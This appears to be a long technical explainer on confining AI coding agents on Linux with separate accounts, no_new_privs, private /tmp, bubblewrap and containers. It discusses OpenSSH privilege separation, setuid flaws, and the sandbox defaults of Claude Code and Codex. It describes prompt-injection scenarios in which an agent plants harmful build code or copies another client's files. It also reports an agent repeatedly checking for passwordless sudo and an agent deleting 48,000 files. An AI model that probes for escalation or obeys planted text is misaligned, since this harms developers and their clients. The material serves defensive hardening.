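The replies also reveal as little as possible. The child receives a signature but never sees the private key, and learns whether a password is right without seeing the password database. An attacker who controls the child can therefore ask for one signature, but can't steal the key to impersonate the server later.

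The first child has to exit after a successful login because only root can switch a process to another user's UID. Its replacement needs all of the first child's connection state, including the encryption keys, message counters and half-processed data. Provos and colleagues call exporting this state "messy", and had to write a special memory allocator for the compression library.

After login, the new child has all the user's rights, including access to the user's files. It still needs the monitor for a few things, such as opening a terminal. The monitor opens the terminal and passes the open file to the child, which Unix allows one process to do for another. The child can use that terminal but gains no right to open others.

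OpenSSH's *README.privsep* (2005) names `sshd` as the account for the first stage and `/var/empty` as the empty directory. It tells administrators to lock the account, give it no usable login shell and not let other daemons use it. The last point matters because the kernel doesn't separate two services that run under the same account. It also doesn't separate the agents that share sucoder's `coder` account.

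### What the split cost and what it would have stopped

Provos and colleagues altered about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000, a small change for a program of this size. Afterwards, 32% of the code they counted, including outside libraries, still ran with root privileges. For OpenSSH's own code, the figure was 25%. They estimated that if errors are spread evenly, two thirds of new ones would no longer give an attacker extra rights. This estimate is rough at best and probably too low, because complicated code that reads data from strangers probably has more errors than the rest, and the split moved much of that code to the side without root.

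Privilege separation hardly changed speed. On a laptop with a 1.13 GHz Pentium III, a login without compression took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and sending a 10 MB file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. The differences with compression were similarly slight, and all the differences were smaller than the measurements' margins of error.

The strongest evidence is a list of five earlier flaws that could have given an attacker root:

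| Where the flaw was | Who could use it | What the split would have left the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A function that checks network packets for a known attack | Anyone who could connect | A child with no rights |
| The zlib compression library | Anyone who could connect | A child with no rights |
| Challenge-response login | Anyone who could connect | A child with no rights |
| Code for connection channels | A logged-in user | The rights that user already had |
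| Passing of Kerberos login tickets | A logged-in user | The rights that user already had |

The designers chose these cases themselves, but they didn't know about some of the flaws when they wrote the code, so they can't have tailored the design to those. The zlib flaw is particularly relevant to coding agents because it was in a third-party library. No review of OpenSSH's own code would have found it, but privilege separation would have contained it. A developer who installs hundreds of packages that nobody on the team has read is in a similar position.

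The design has limits that also apply to an agent's account. Provos and colleagues assume that the kernel has no exploitable flaws. An attacker in the child can still use up memory and processor time and connect to other services on the machine or the local network, some of which may trust any connection from that address. They recommend a separate tool to restrict this, just as an agent's account needs a firewall rule.

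Privilege separation also doesn't help when the error is in the part that keeps root. In July 2024, OpenSSH 9.8 fixed a flaw that could let a remote attacker run code as root on many Linux systems because the faulty code ran in a privileged process. The same release moved the code that handles each connection into a separate program, `sshd-session`.

### From parts of a program to whole programs

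OpenSSH's *release 7.5*, from 2017, removed the option to turn off privilege separation, which had been on by default for almost 15 years. Other programs have been slow to adopt it. Lefeuvre and colleagues conclude that dividing programs this way is still far from common practice, and that developers who do it mostly work out the division by hand. Deciding which part needs which rights requires someone who knows the program well.

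Giving each whole program its own account takes much less work, because nobody has to change the program's internal structure. On desktop computers, though, accounts traditionally separate people, and all of one person's programs share a UID. This protects the operating system better than it protects the person. In the mailing-list post *So, the security industry has given up on the principles of least privilege*, Zalewski (2009) mocked the idea that limited accounts helped home users much. He argued that they might only save the victim from reinstalling the machine, since an attacker who broke into one could still steal the owner's mail and get into their bank account.

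Android avoids this by giving each app its own UID when the user installs it. An app's private files belong to that UID, so a game can't read a banking app's data even though the same person uses both. When an app wants the owner's contacts or the camera, it asks a system process, which checks whether the owner has granted permission. That process works much like OpenSSH's monitor. UIDs weren't enough on their own, so newer versions of Android add kernel rules that, among other things, stop an app from making its private files readable by every other app.

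On Linux servers, systemd can do the same for background services. An administrator adds a line such as `User=shop` to a service's configuration to run it under that account. With `DynamicUser=yes`, systemd instead picks an unused UID when the service starts and releases it when the service stops. This setting also makes most of the file system read-only to the service and gives it a private temporary directory, partly because any file left behind would belong to the next service that received the same UID. Similarly, if a developer deletes an agent's account but not its files, a new account may get the old UID and own them.

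Android normally gives each app its own UID. A separate account does the same for a coding agent on a developer's laptop, while the developer's other programs still share one UID.

### Bernstein's objection

By 2007 Bernstein had come to think that much of qmail's own separation had been pointless. In a paper that year, he called minimizing privilege a "distraction" and the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He argued that taking rights away from a faulty program may reduce the damage but almost never removes the security hole, so programmers still have to find and fix the fault.

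One of the paper's examples is a small program that looked up Internet addresses for the Netscape browser. Researchers had shown how to keep it from reading or writing the local disk. This restriction was sensible, but it didn't protect what an attacker would want to control, which was the addresses the program returned. An attacker who took over the program could still change them and so redirect the user's web connections.

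Bernstein makes the same criticism of qmail. An attacker who took over qmail-remote would control only the `qmailr` account, not root. But that account handles all outgoing mail, so the attacker could read and alter it, which would be a disaster for the server's users. Bernstein thinks qmail had a good security record because it had very few bugs, and says that separating its accounts "didn't help at all".

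Bernstein's alternative is to reduce the amount of trusted code. He counts code as trusted if it could violate the user's security requirements by misbehaving in any way, whether or not anyone has decided to trust it. The paper's example of untrusted code is a program that converts a JPEG image into a plain bitmap. Root can start it under a UID that nothing else uses, in an empty chroot, with limits that prevent it from opening files or starting other processes. It can then only read the image and write the bitmap. Someone who takes over the program with a malicious image can choose the bitmap's contents, but anyone who supplies an image can already do that.

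This sandbox uses the same tools as OpenSSH's first child, including a separate UID. Bernstein's recommendation differs from least privilege, although several commenters on Schneier's *Thoughts on the Security of qmail* (2007) thought it was the same idea. Least privilege removes all access the program doesn't need, while Bernstein asks whether the program can still harm what the user wants to protect. qmail-remote satisfies least privilege but fails Bernstein's test, because it needs access to the outgoing mail to send it.

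The usual reply is that nobody knows in advance which code has faults, so it makes sense to limit the harm a fault can do. *Qmail retrospective* (2025) compares an attacker who crashes an online shop with one who steals the customers' names, addresses and credit cards. The shop has to fix the fault in both cases, but its customers suffer lasting harm only in the second. Bernstein's own count of Sendmail flaws supports this reply, since eleven of the twenty would have been harmless if Sendmail hadn't been setuid.

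qmail's later history supports it too. In 2005, Georgi Guninski reported flaws in qmail that could appear when a process had gigabytes of memory. Bernstein dismissed the report because nobody gave the receiving program, qmail-smtpd, that much. According to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport agent allows RCE*, researchers at the security company Qualys later found a way to exploit one of the flaws and run code on a server remotely. They did it through qmail-local, which typically had no such memory limit. Debian released corrected packages in May 2020, as Bonaccorso (2020) announced in *netqmail security update*. Bernstein still didn't consider it a flaw in qmail and blamed the operating system's startup scripts, according to Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020).

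Because qmail-local runs as the recipient and never as root, an attacker who took it over got one user's account instead of the entire server. Bernstein's point holds for that user, whose mail was what needed protecting. But the separate accounts did much to protect everyone else on the server, fifteen years after Bernstein had judged the fault harmless.

Bernstein is right that a boundary is useful only if the things worth protecting are on the other side of it, which is a reason to choose the boundary carefully rather than do without one. A developer mostly needs to protect the cloud keys, the other clients' repositories and the photos in the home directory, and a separate account puts those out of the agent's reach.

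### How far the comparison with agents goes

OpenSSH's child process has a fixed task, so its designers could list every request it would need to make, in order, and refuse the rest. Nobody can write such a list for a coding agent. Fixing a bug may involve reading any file in the project, installing a package, starting a server or deleting a directory, and the same command can be right in one session and disastrous in the next. The kernel can check only whether UID 1001 has permission to delete a file, so it will allow a permitted deletion even when the deletion is a mistake.

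An agent's account needs more access than the `sshd` account because an agent has to use the files it edits, compilers, package managers and usually the network. The agent is more like OpenSSH's second child process, which runs after login with all of the user's rights, than the first, which runs before login. OpenSSH's designers didn't try to protect the user's files from the second child, because by then the user was entitled to them. A developer who runs an agent under a separate account chooses which files that account can access.

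Android is a closer match to coding agents than any of the daemons. Its apps come from strangers and do many different things, and separate UIDs still keep them out of each other's data. But an Android app doesn't normally write programs for the phone's owner to run with full rights, and writing programs is a coding agent's purpose.

In Bernstein's terms, this keeps the agent in the trusted code. The image converter is harmless because its output is only a picture. An agent's output is source code, test scripts and build files, which the developer then runs as UID 1000. If a malicious web page gets the agent to add harmful code to a build file, the separate account contains that code only until the developer runs `make`. The kernel then lets it run with the developer's permissions, because the developer started it. The review before merging has to do the job of OpenSSH's monitor, but the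 monitor checks a few short messages in a fixed format, while the reviewer may have to check a thousand lines of new code.

A coding agent is also easier to attack than sshd's child. To take over the child, an attacker has to find a programming error and work out how to exploit it. Prompt injection needs no such error, because the agent is meant to read text and act on it. Provos and colleagues still assumed the worst case for sshd, in which the attacker had complete control of the child and could make any system call available to it, and then asked what the attacker could still reach. That is also the right way to plan an agent's account, partly because it doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists manipulation.

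Other daemon practices apply to agents with little change. Each agent should have its own account, with a locked password and a clean environment at startup. The agent should also get the results of sensitive operations without the secrets they require. For example, a developer can push the agent's commits, much as OpenSSH's monitor signs messages for its child process.

A developer can extend this with small helper programs that the agent may run through sudo, each of which does one fixed thing, such as restarting a test database. Each helper is then a small monitor and needs the same care. Lefeuvre and colleagues describe checking what crosses the boundary as a key problem of any such division. When the check fails, the privileged side can become a "confused deputy", which misuses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. A helper that runs the project's tests under the developer's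 UID would be unsafe, because the agent can edit the tests and so run anything as the developer. A safer helper takes no arguments, belongs to root and uses no file that the agent can change.

Bernstein warns that an operating system's protection means little once a single program handles data from several sources, since the system does nothing to prevent one message in a mail reader from being used to steal another. An agent that works for two clients under one account has the same problem. Someone who plants text in the first client's repository can get the agent to copy the second client's files, and every permission check will succeed. Running the agent under a separate account for each client would stop this.

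## Shared /tmp, setuid programs and other places where accounts meet

File permissions keep two accounts out of each other's files, but the accounts still write to the same temporary directories, run the same installed programs, connect to the same background services and appear in the same list of processes. Each of these has a known class of weakness, and most have a standard fix that a developer can check or enable in a few minutes.

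### Temporary directories

Linux has two directories, `/tmp` and `/var/tmp`, where programs can put short-lived files such as half-finished downloads. Every account can write to both. Most systems keep `/tmp` in memory and empty it at each reboot, according to systemd's *Using /tmp/ and /var/tmp/ Safely*, while `/var/tmp` is on disk and suits larger files.

Both directories normally have mode 1777, which gives everyone full access to the directory and sets the sticky bit. The sticky bit means that only a file's owner, the directory's owner and root can delete the file, so an agent can't delete the developer's temporary files.

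The agent can often read the developer's files in `/tmp`. With the usual umask of 022, a database dump that the developer saves there has mode 644, which lets any account read it, and no parent directory blocks access. This is probably the most likely leak through `/tmp`, and it requires no attack.

Most advisories describe a weakness involving file names. All accounts share one set of names in `/tmp`, so if a program always uses the same name, another account can create that file first. The program may then fail or use a file that somebody else controls. If the other account plants a symbolic link under that name, the program may use its own rights, which may be root's, to write to a file elsewhere. The Linux kernel's *Documentation for /proc/sys/fs/* refers to hundreds of examples over the years. In Fedora's *Change several dangerous domains to use PrivateTmp in their unit file* (2012),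 the developer Daniel Walsh wrote that a new one seemed to turn up every week.

Programs can avoid the problem by not using guessable names. The library function `mkstemp` picks a random name and creates the file in one step, and Linux can also create a temporary file with no name.

Many programs don't take this care, so the kernel has settings that protect them:

- **Symbolic links.** In a sticky directory that everyone can write to, the kernel follows a link only if it belongs to the user following it or to the directory's owner. A root process therefore won't follow a link that the agent left in `/tmp`.
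- **Hard links.** A hard link is a second name for the same file. Users can't create one to a file they don't own unless they can both read and write it. Among other things, this stops them from keeping an old, faulty setuid program alive after the administrator has updated it.
- **Existing files and named pipes.** A program that expects to create a new file in such a directory can't accidentally open one that another user put there.

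According to Ubuntu's *File handling*, Ubuntu has restricted hard links since version 10.10, and its modern releases restrict symbolic links too. The developer nodiscc notes in a server configuration project that Debian 11 and 12 turn on all of these protections by default.

The symbolic link protection doesn't cover a project folder that the developer and the agent share, because such a folder typically has mode 2770, which doesn't include the sticky bit. If the agent leaves a link there, a program that the developer runs may follow it with the developer's rights. This can cause damage even if the agent isn't malicious. When Claude Code deleted 48,000 files, the trouble started with folders that pointed somewhere else. Separate clones make such links easier to catch, since git records a new link as a link and shows it in the diff.

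### Private temporary directories

A service can also have its own `/tmp` through systemd's `PrivateTmp` setting (Red Hat, 2014). Before starting the service, systemd creates a new directory and mounts it as `/tmp` in a namespace made for that service. The service can use it like an ordinary `/tmp`, but other ordinary accounts can't get at the files in it. The Apache web server and the CUPS printing service have had this setting on by default since Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7. systemd's guidance recommends the setting but advises programmers to keep avoiding guessable names, because it doesn't work in some containers.

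An agent that a developer starts from a terminal doesn't get a private `/tmp` automatically. The simplest substitute is to set the environment variable `TMPDIR` to a directory in the agent's home with mode 700. Programs that read `TMPDIR` put their temporary files there, but programs with `/tmp` written into their code still use `/tmp`. agent-as-unix-user clears the environment, so its users have to pass `TMPDIR` with `--env` or set it in the agent's own startup files.

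Most systems don't limit how much of `/tmp` each user can fill, so an agent can leave the developer's programs without room for their temporary files. By default, systemd deletes files that nobody has read or changed for 10 days in `/tmp` and 30 days in `/var/tmp`. SuCoder keeps its mirrors in `/var/tmp`, so a developer who returns to a task after a long break may find some of the files gone, unless the mirrors are exempt from the clean-up.

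In 2026, this clean-up contributed to a serious flaw in snapd, which manages Ubuntu's "snap" packages and gives them a private `/tmp`. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-3888* (2026), a local attacker could gain root by re-creating that private directory after the clean-up had deleted it. Qualys' *CVE-2026-3888* (2026) reports that the flaw affected default installations of Ubuntu Desktop 24.04 and later. Ubuntu made the flaw public on 17 March and lists fixed versions of snapd for releases back to 16.04.

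### Why setuid programs are risky

To change a password, a user must change a file that only root can write. Unix allows this through `passwd`, a setuid program that runs as root no matter who starts it and is supposed to change only that user's entry. `sudo` and `su` rely on the same mechanism. An agent's account can start all three, just as the developer's can.

Setuid-root programs are dangerous because they run with root's rights but act on input from users who don't have those rights. Boccassi (2024), in *File systemd-socket-activation.patch of Package polkit*, calls setuid programs harmful because unprivileged attackers control the conditions in which they run, including the environment variables, the working directory and any files that are already open. A daemon that the system starts at boot inherits none of this from a user. Security researcher Solar Designer, quoted in Kicksecure's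 *SUID Disabler and Permission Hardener*, points out that the exposed code also includes the loader that starts the program and parts of the kernel.

Advisories usually call the resulting flaws "local privilege escalation", which means that the attacker must already have an account on the machine. A coding agent with its own account meets that condition, so fixes for these flaws are as urgent as web browser updates, even on a laptop with one human user.

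Tools for running agents under another account also depend on setuid programs, because switching a process to another user's UID requires root privileges. SuCoder uses sudo, while agent-as-unix-user installs its own setuid helper. The helper clears the environment and drops the developer's groups, and its copy of the agent's UID and GID is fixed when the tool compiles it, as shown in the commands on the PyPI page. It therefore doesn't need to accept an account name from the caller, and it has far less code than sudo. However, the agent's primary group is the group allowed to run it, so a flaw in the helper could be as serious as a flaw in sudo. A developer can avoid both programs by logging in to the agent's account over SSH on the same machine.

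### Flaws in sudo and polkit, 2022 to 2026

Linux desktops use a service called polkit to decide whether a user may do things like mount a disk. Its `pkexec` command runs a program as another user, much as sudo does. Qualys' *PwnKit* (2022) reported a memory error in `pkexec` that any unprivileged user could exploit. Qualys called the error easy to exploit, and every major Linux distribution installed `pkexec` by default. Installing the patched polkit package fixed the error.

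In June 2025, sudo 1.9.17p1 fixed two flaws listed in FreeBSD's vulnerability database. One mattered only if the sudoers file, which lists who may run what, allowed a user to run commands on a different host. The other, CVE-2025-32463, was in an option for running a command inside a chroot, and let an attacker run any command as root even if the sudoers file didn't allow it. Leaving the agent's account out of that file would therefore not have protected against the second flaw.

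The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility* lists sudo versions 1.9.14 to 1.9.17 as affected. SecurityWeek reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had warned that attackers had exploited the flaw. Sudo's maintainer has deprecated the chroot option and plans to remove it.

Another sudo flaw, in the code that sends mail, followed in March 2026. Sudo is meant to give up its root rights before it starts the mail program, but it started the program even if giving them up failed. SUSE rates the flaw "important", with a severity of 7.4 out of 10, and describes an attack as highly complex. Ubuntu's *[USN-8092-1] Sudo vulnerability* (2026) lists corrected packages for three releases.

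Anyone who writes a launcher for an agent could make the same mistake. If the switch to the agent's account fails and the launcher continues, the agent runs with more rights than the developer intended. Running `id` through the launcher shows which UID and groups the agent gets.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-4897* (2026) describes a smaller polkit problem from the same month, which let a local user exhaust the machine's memory by sending very long input to one of polkit's setuid programs. The fix introduced a memory error, which Red Hat's *Bug 2528347 (CVE-2026-85498)* (2026) rates as low severity.

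### Fewer setuid programs

Distributions are trying several ways to reduce this risk. For example, Ubuntu 26.04 LTS uses sudo-rs, a version of sudo written in Rust, by default and keeps the original as a fallback, according to Ubuntu. Rust prevents most memory errors of the kind behind PwnKit, but not logic errors such as the one in sudo's chroot option.

Polkit's developers have taken the more thorough approach of making setuid unnecessary. openSUSE (2026) notes that in polkit 127, the program that checks passwords can run without setuid. The user's session connects to a socket instead of starting the program directly, and systemd starts it as root with a clean environment. The program identifies the calling process through the kernel, so it doesn't have to rely on information from the caller.

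Kali Linux returned to an older polkit in January 2026 after this change left users unable to mount disks, though one of its developers called the downgrade temporary. Kicksecure, a security-focused distribution, disables many setuid programs by default but keeps sudo because its developers consider a desktop unusable without it.

Administrators can also turn off setuid for a whole file system with the mount option `nosuid`, which a commenter mentions in FreeBSD Forums' *The upcoming death of setuid/setgid on Linux*. The kernel then runs setuid programs stored there with the caller's ordinary rights. The option suits file systems that users can write to, such as those holding `/tmp` and `/home`, and doesn't interfere with setgid directories for sharing projects. Sudo still works, since it is normally on the main system disk, but the option would break agent-as-unix-user, which keeps its setuid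 helper in the agent's home.

### The no_new_privs flag

For an agent, the most direct fix is the `no_new_privs` flag, available since Linux 3.5. The Linux kernel documentation describes it as a general replacement for ad hoc fixes, such as barring unprivileged processes from using chroot because they could then give a setuid program a false password file.

Any process can set the no_new_privs flag on itself. Every process it starts inherits the flag, and nothing can remove it. Starting a setuid program then no longer changes the UID, so if the agent runs sudo, sudo runs under the agent's own UID, 1001, and fails. The flag is more valuable than any single update because it also protects against setuid flaws that nobody has found yet.

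The launcher has to switch to the agent's account before it sets the flag, or the switch itself will fail. The steps on agent-as-unix-user's project page don't include the flag, but a developer can add it with the standard Linux tool `setpriv`:

`au run -- setpriv --no-new-privs claude`

Another way is to start the agent through `systemd-run` with `NoNewPrivileges=yes`, adding `PrivateTmp=yes` to give it a private `/tmp`. In either case, the flag is on if `/proc/self/status`, read from inside the agent's session, contains the line `NoNewPrivs: 1`.

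With the flag set, the agent can no longer use the small sudo helpers described earlier, such as one that restarts a test database. The developer would have to turn each helper into a service that accepts requests over a socket, as polkit's developers did. The flag also applies only to the process that set it and any descendants, so it doesn't cover programs that a scheduler such as cron starts separately for the agent's account. An agent's account rarely needs scheduled jobs, and an administrator can deny them.

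openSUSE offers an optional package that turns the flag on for the entire system. openSUSE's *File README of Package enable-no_new_privs* warns that no setuid or setgid program will work afterwards and lists replacements. For sudo, su and pkexec, the replacement is `run0`, which asks systemd to start a command as root instead of becoming root itself. Kukuk (2026), in *Making NoNewPrivs the default*, the abstract of a conference talk, writes that running a system this way is already possible without problems for many uses, but that some cases still don't work.

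### Passwordless sudo and the docker group

An agent doesn't need to exploit a flaw if its account already has administrator rights. Passwordless sudo lets scripts and administrators run privileged commands without someone at the keyboard to enter a password, and many cloud images give it to their default user. Operators may want to give it to agents too, because agents often need to install packages.

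In *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account*, a developer who saw an agent repeatedly check for passwordless sudo blames whoever gives an agent such access more than the agent. One person's observation can't establish how common the behavior is or why the agent did it, but it suggests that an agent may well find a forgotten sudo rule without an attacker's help.

An administrator can list the agent's sudo rules with `sudo -l -U agent`, and ideally there are none. Even a rule that allows a single command can give the agent root access if that command can start other programs or write to any file, as many editors and package managers can.

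Membership of the `docker` group has a similar effect. Docker's background service always runs as root, and the `docker` command sends it requests through a socket. Members of the group can use that socket without sudo, and Docker warns that membership "grants root-level privileges to the user".

Docker also documents a compromise in which developers stay out of the group and type a group password to open a shell with access to the socket. Most of a developer's programs then can't reach Docker. Docker says this isn't a boundary against malicious code running under the same account, because that code can change the commands or settings the developer later uses in that shell. An agent with its own account can't normally change those, so the developer can keep using Docker while the agent stays out of the group.

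If the agent needs to run containers, Docker's *Rootless mode* can be installed under the agent's account. It runs both the Docker service and its containers without root, so the agent doesn't gain control of the rest of the machine. Docker recommends either this mode or a virtual machine for stronger isolation.

After removing an agent from the `docker` group, the developer should stop all of the agent's processes, including any in the background, because a running process keeps its group membership until it exits.

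### Services on the same machine

Developers' machines run many services for local use, such as databases, test web servers and system daemons. File permissions don't protect these services' network ports. Many developers also leave test databases without a password because they assume nobody else uses the machine, which is no longer true once an agent has its own account.

The usual fix is to require a password or to use a Unix socket instead of a port. A Unix socket appears in the file system, so permission bits control who can connect, and the service can get the caller's UID from the kernel. Postgres can use that UID to log each Unix account in as its own database user without a password. This would suit the setup at Illuminated Computing, where Claude Code has its own unprivileged Postgres users.

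The firewall rules on agent-as-unix-user's project page also apply to connections within the machine, so the final "drop" rule stops the agent from connecting to the developer's database port. The rule also blocks most connections to test servers that the agent starts, so the developer has to add exceptions for those ports.

Services that run as root carry more risk. One such service is PackageKit, which installs and removes software. Deutsche Telekom's *Pack2TheRoot (CVE-2026-41651)* (2026) disclosed that any local user could get PackageKit to install or remove system packages without authorization, and so gain full root access. The flaw affected default installations of several distributions and had a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

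The `no_new_privs` flag doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the service already has root and the agent only has to send it a request. This is a drawback of replacing setuid programs with services, which start in clean conditions but still have to check every request correctly. Besides installing updates promptly, a developer can disable root services that the machine doesn't need.

### Secrets in process listings

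On most Linux systems, any account can list all running processes along with the full command that started each one, so a password or key typed as part of a command is visible to every account while the command runs. Environment variables are safer, because the kernel checks UIDs before it reveals a process's variables.

agent-as-unix-user's own documentation has an example that passes an API key this way, as an argument to `--env`. The agent is supposed to have that key, so the exposure matters mainly if the machine has other accounts, such as one for a second agent. The developer's shell may also save the command in its history. It is safer to keep the key in a file with mode 600 in the agent's home and load it from there.

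If the developer types a production password into a command in another window, the agent can see it in the process list. Administrators can hide each user's processes from other users with the `hidepid` mount option for `/proc`, the directory where the kernel publishes this information. Most distributions leave the option off, partly because some system services need to see everyone's processes.

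### Which fixes are on by default

| Weakness | Standard fix | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted links in `/tmp` | The kernel's link protections | Yes, on Ubuntu and Debian |
| Readable files and guessable names in `/tmp` | A private temporary directory | For some services, but not for an agent's account |
| Flaws in setuid programs | Prompt updates and fewer such programs | Partly; most distributions still include a setuid sudo |
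| An agent using setuid programs | `no_new_privs` | No; the developer has to set it |
| Setuid programs on disks that users can write to | `nosuid` | Depends on how each disk is mounted |
| Passwordless sudo | No sudo rules for the agent | Usually, for a newly created ordinary account |
| Root access through Docker | Keep the agent out of the `docker` group, or use rootless mode | New accounts aren't in the group; rootless mode is optional |
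| Local services without a password | Passwords, or Unix sockets with permissions | Depends on the service |
| Secrets in process listings | Keep secrets out of commands; `hidepid` | No |

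## How bubblewrap and containers narrow what an agent sees

A separate account leaves everything on the machine in place and relies on the kernel to refuse access. An agent that tries to read `/home/dev/client/.env` gets "Permission denied", but it can still list the developer's processes, use the same `/tmp` and connect to a local database. Bubblewrap and containers instead give the agent's processes their own view of the machine, with some things left out. If the same file is left out, trying to read it returns "No such file or directory".

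Under a separate account, the agent can read any file that somebody forgot to restrict. If a sandbox instead starts with an empty filesystem, the agent can read only what somebody added, so an oversight is more likely to break a tool than to leak a secret. The difference is often smaller in practice, because Claude Code and Codex make nearly the whole disk visible by default.

### Mount, process and network namespaces

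A process can have its own namespace of one kind and share the others with the rest of the machine. A mount namespace determines which directories are visible to the process, and at which paths. It relies mainly on bind mounts, which make an existing directory appear at a chosen path, either writable or read-only. If the namespace contains only `/usr` and one project, the process can't open the developer's SSH key, even if it runs under the developer's UID.

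A process namespace, or PID namespace, has its own list of processes. The agent can't see or signal processes outside it, so it can't read passwords from other programs' command lines. A new network namespace contains only a private `localhost`, so the agent can't reach the internet or the developer's test database. Other namespaces cover shared memory and the machine's name.

### Why a sandboxed process may report itself as root

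In a user namespace, a process can have one UID inside and another outside. The kernel records the mapping in a table called `uid_map`. According to Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, each line has three numbers: a starting UID inside, the matching UID outside, and how many consecutive UIDs the line covers. The line `0 1000 1` makes outside UID 1000 appear inside as UID 0, which is root. If a process in this namespace looks up its own UID, it gets 0. If it opens a file, the kernel converts 0 back to 1000 and checks the permission bits as usual.

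Without help from a privileged program, an ordinary user can map only their own UID, so the mapping can't give the developer another user's identity on the host.

This confused a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The user was working under an ordinary account, `vscode`, in a dev container (a container that holds a project's development tools), but the agent's commands ran as root. A reply in the forum thread *Commands run as root instead of vscode in Dev Container* explains that this is normal when Cursor's Linux sandbox is on, and that file operations "still map back to the real user's UID".

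The agent had gained no access to other users' files, but the new name made Maven, a Java build tool, look for its downloaded libraries in `/root/.m2` instead of `/home/vscode/.m2`. The reply suggests setting `HOME` or `MAVEN_USER_HOME`, and notes that some Java tools ignore `HOME` and look up the user in the system's database. It also offers the option of replacing the sandbox with a list of commands that may run automatically. That is a poor substitute, because the list doesn't limit what those commands can reach.

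Root inside a user namespace has some real powers. Linux divides root's rights into units called capabilities. A process that creates a user namespace gets all of them, but only over things that belong to that namespace. For example, it can rearrange directories in its own mount namespace, which lets an ordinary user build a sandbox without being root on the machine itself. It can't set the clock or load a kernel module, because those affect the whole machine.

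### Seccomp and Landlock

Two other kernel features restrict a process without changing what it can see. One is seccomp, which lets a process install a filter that the kernel runs before each system call. Child processes inherit the filter. The filter can check which call the process is making and the raw numbers passed with it, but it can't look up a file name in the process's memory. It can block a whole call or one type of network socket, but it can't block opening `.env` while allowing `README.md`.

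Landlock lets a process give the kernel a list of directories that it may read or write. The kernel then enforces that list on the process and its children. Newer versions can also restrict TCP ports and, from Linux 6.12, signals and some local sockets. Landlock refuses access much as permission bits do, but it also applies to files that the process's own UID owns. It does not require root.

### A bubblewrap launch, step by step

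The command below, adapted from an example in Bubblewrap's documentation, opens a shell that can see the installed programs and one project. It is too minimal for everyday work, but it shows how Bubblewrap limits what a process can see.

```
bwrap --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net --new-session \
    --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
    --tmpfs /tmp --bind /home/dev/shop /home/dev/shop \
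    --proc /proc --dev /dev \
    bash
```

Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* describes what the options do:

1. `bwrap` starts under the developer's UID and creates new user, process, network and mount namespaces. An ordinary user needs the user namespace to be allowed to create the others.
2. It makes an empty root directory in memory, which the rest of the machine can't see.
3. It works through the file options in order. `/usr` appears read-only, `/tmp` is new and empty, and the project is writable. `/home/dev` also exists, because `bwrap` creates missing parent directories, but it contains only `shop`.
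4. It gives up its capabilities and sets the `no_new_privs` flag, so sudo doesn't work inside.
5. It starts the shell. When the last process in the sandbox exits, the temporary root disappears, and changes to the project remain.

Bubblewrap's `--new-session` option disconnects the sandbox from the developer's terminal. Without this option or an equivalent seccomp filter, a sandboxed program could feed keystrokes to the terminal and run commands outside the sandbox.

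The order of the file options matters. A launcher can show the entire disk read-only, then make the project writable, then make the project's `.git` directory read-only again. If the read-only disk came last, it would cover the writable project.

Outside the namespace, the shell still runs as UID 1000, so its files belong to the developer and nobody has to set up shared groups or access control lists. This spares the developer the constant permission changes that led McCanna to give up on a separate account. But the agent also has all the developer's rights over whatever it can see. If someone binds `/home/dev` instead of `/home/dev/shop`, the agent can again reach the SSH keys and the other clients' files.

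According to its documentation, bubblewrap is "not a complete, ready-made sandbox", and the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it. Access to even one socket can undo that protection, since a process that can reach the socket for D-Bus, the desktop's messaging system, may be able to have systemd run commands outside the sandbox. A real agent also needs much more than the example provides, including its own settings, certificates and language tools, and the developer has to decide about each one.

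### Containers and the root user inside them

A container uses the same kernel features and adds an image, a packaged file system with its own programs and libraries. The developer mounts the project into the container and doesn't have to pick other directories from the host's disk. The agent can install packages in the container without changing the host, and a team can share the same setup. But somebody has to build the image and keep it up to date.

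In a standard Docker installation, root inside a container is normally also UID 0 to the host's kernel, because Docker doesn't create a user namespace by default. Other namespaces, a reduced set of capabilities and a seccomp filter limit what it can do, but files it creates in a mounted project belong to root on the host. In Docker's rootless mode, root inside the container maps to the ordinary user who runs Docker.

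Even root in a container may lack the privileges needed to build a sandbox. OpenAI's *fix(linux-sandbox): always unshare bwrap userns* records that Codex's sandbox failed with "Operation not permitted" when Codex ran as root inside a container without the capability needed to create namespaces. The fix makes bubblewrap create a user namespace first, which supplies that capability.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish example dev containers with a firewall. Anthropic recommends running Claude Code in a container as an ordinary user, and Claude Code won't start as root if permission prompts are off. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a dev container with Codex's own sandbox off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials. OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

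### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

On Linux, both agents use bubblewrap to confine shell commands. Anthropic chose it to avoid the overhead of starting and managing a container. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Codex restricted file access with Landlock and network access with seccomp. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) shows that bubblewrap became the default in March 2026, with Landlock kept as a legacy option, and that Codex still adds a seccomp filter.

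| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes |
| Commands can read | The whole computer, except certain denied directories | Almost everything |
| Commands can write to | The working directory, a temporary directory for the user, and any directories the developer adds | The workspace, including temporary directories such as `/tmp` |
| Read-only within those areas | Claude Code's settings and skills, Git hooks and configuration, shell startup files | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` |
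| Network | Through a proxy, with no hosts allowed at first | Off |
| If the sandbox can't start | Commands run without it | Commands fail |

With these defaults, a sandboxed command can read the developer's SSH keys, while an agent under a plain separate account can't, as long as other accounts have no access to the developer's home directory. The network restrictions offset much of this risk by making it hard to send a key anywhere, but they don't help if the developer allows a host that could pass the key to an attacker.

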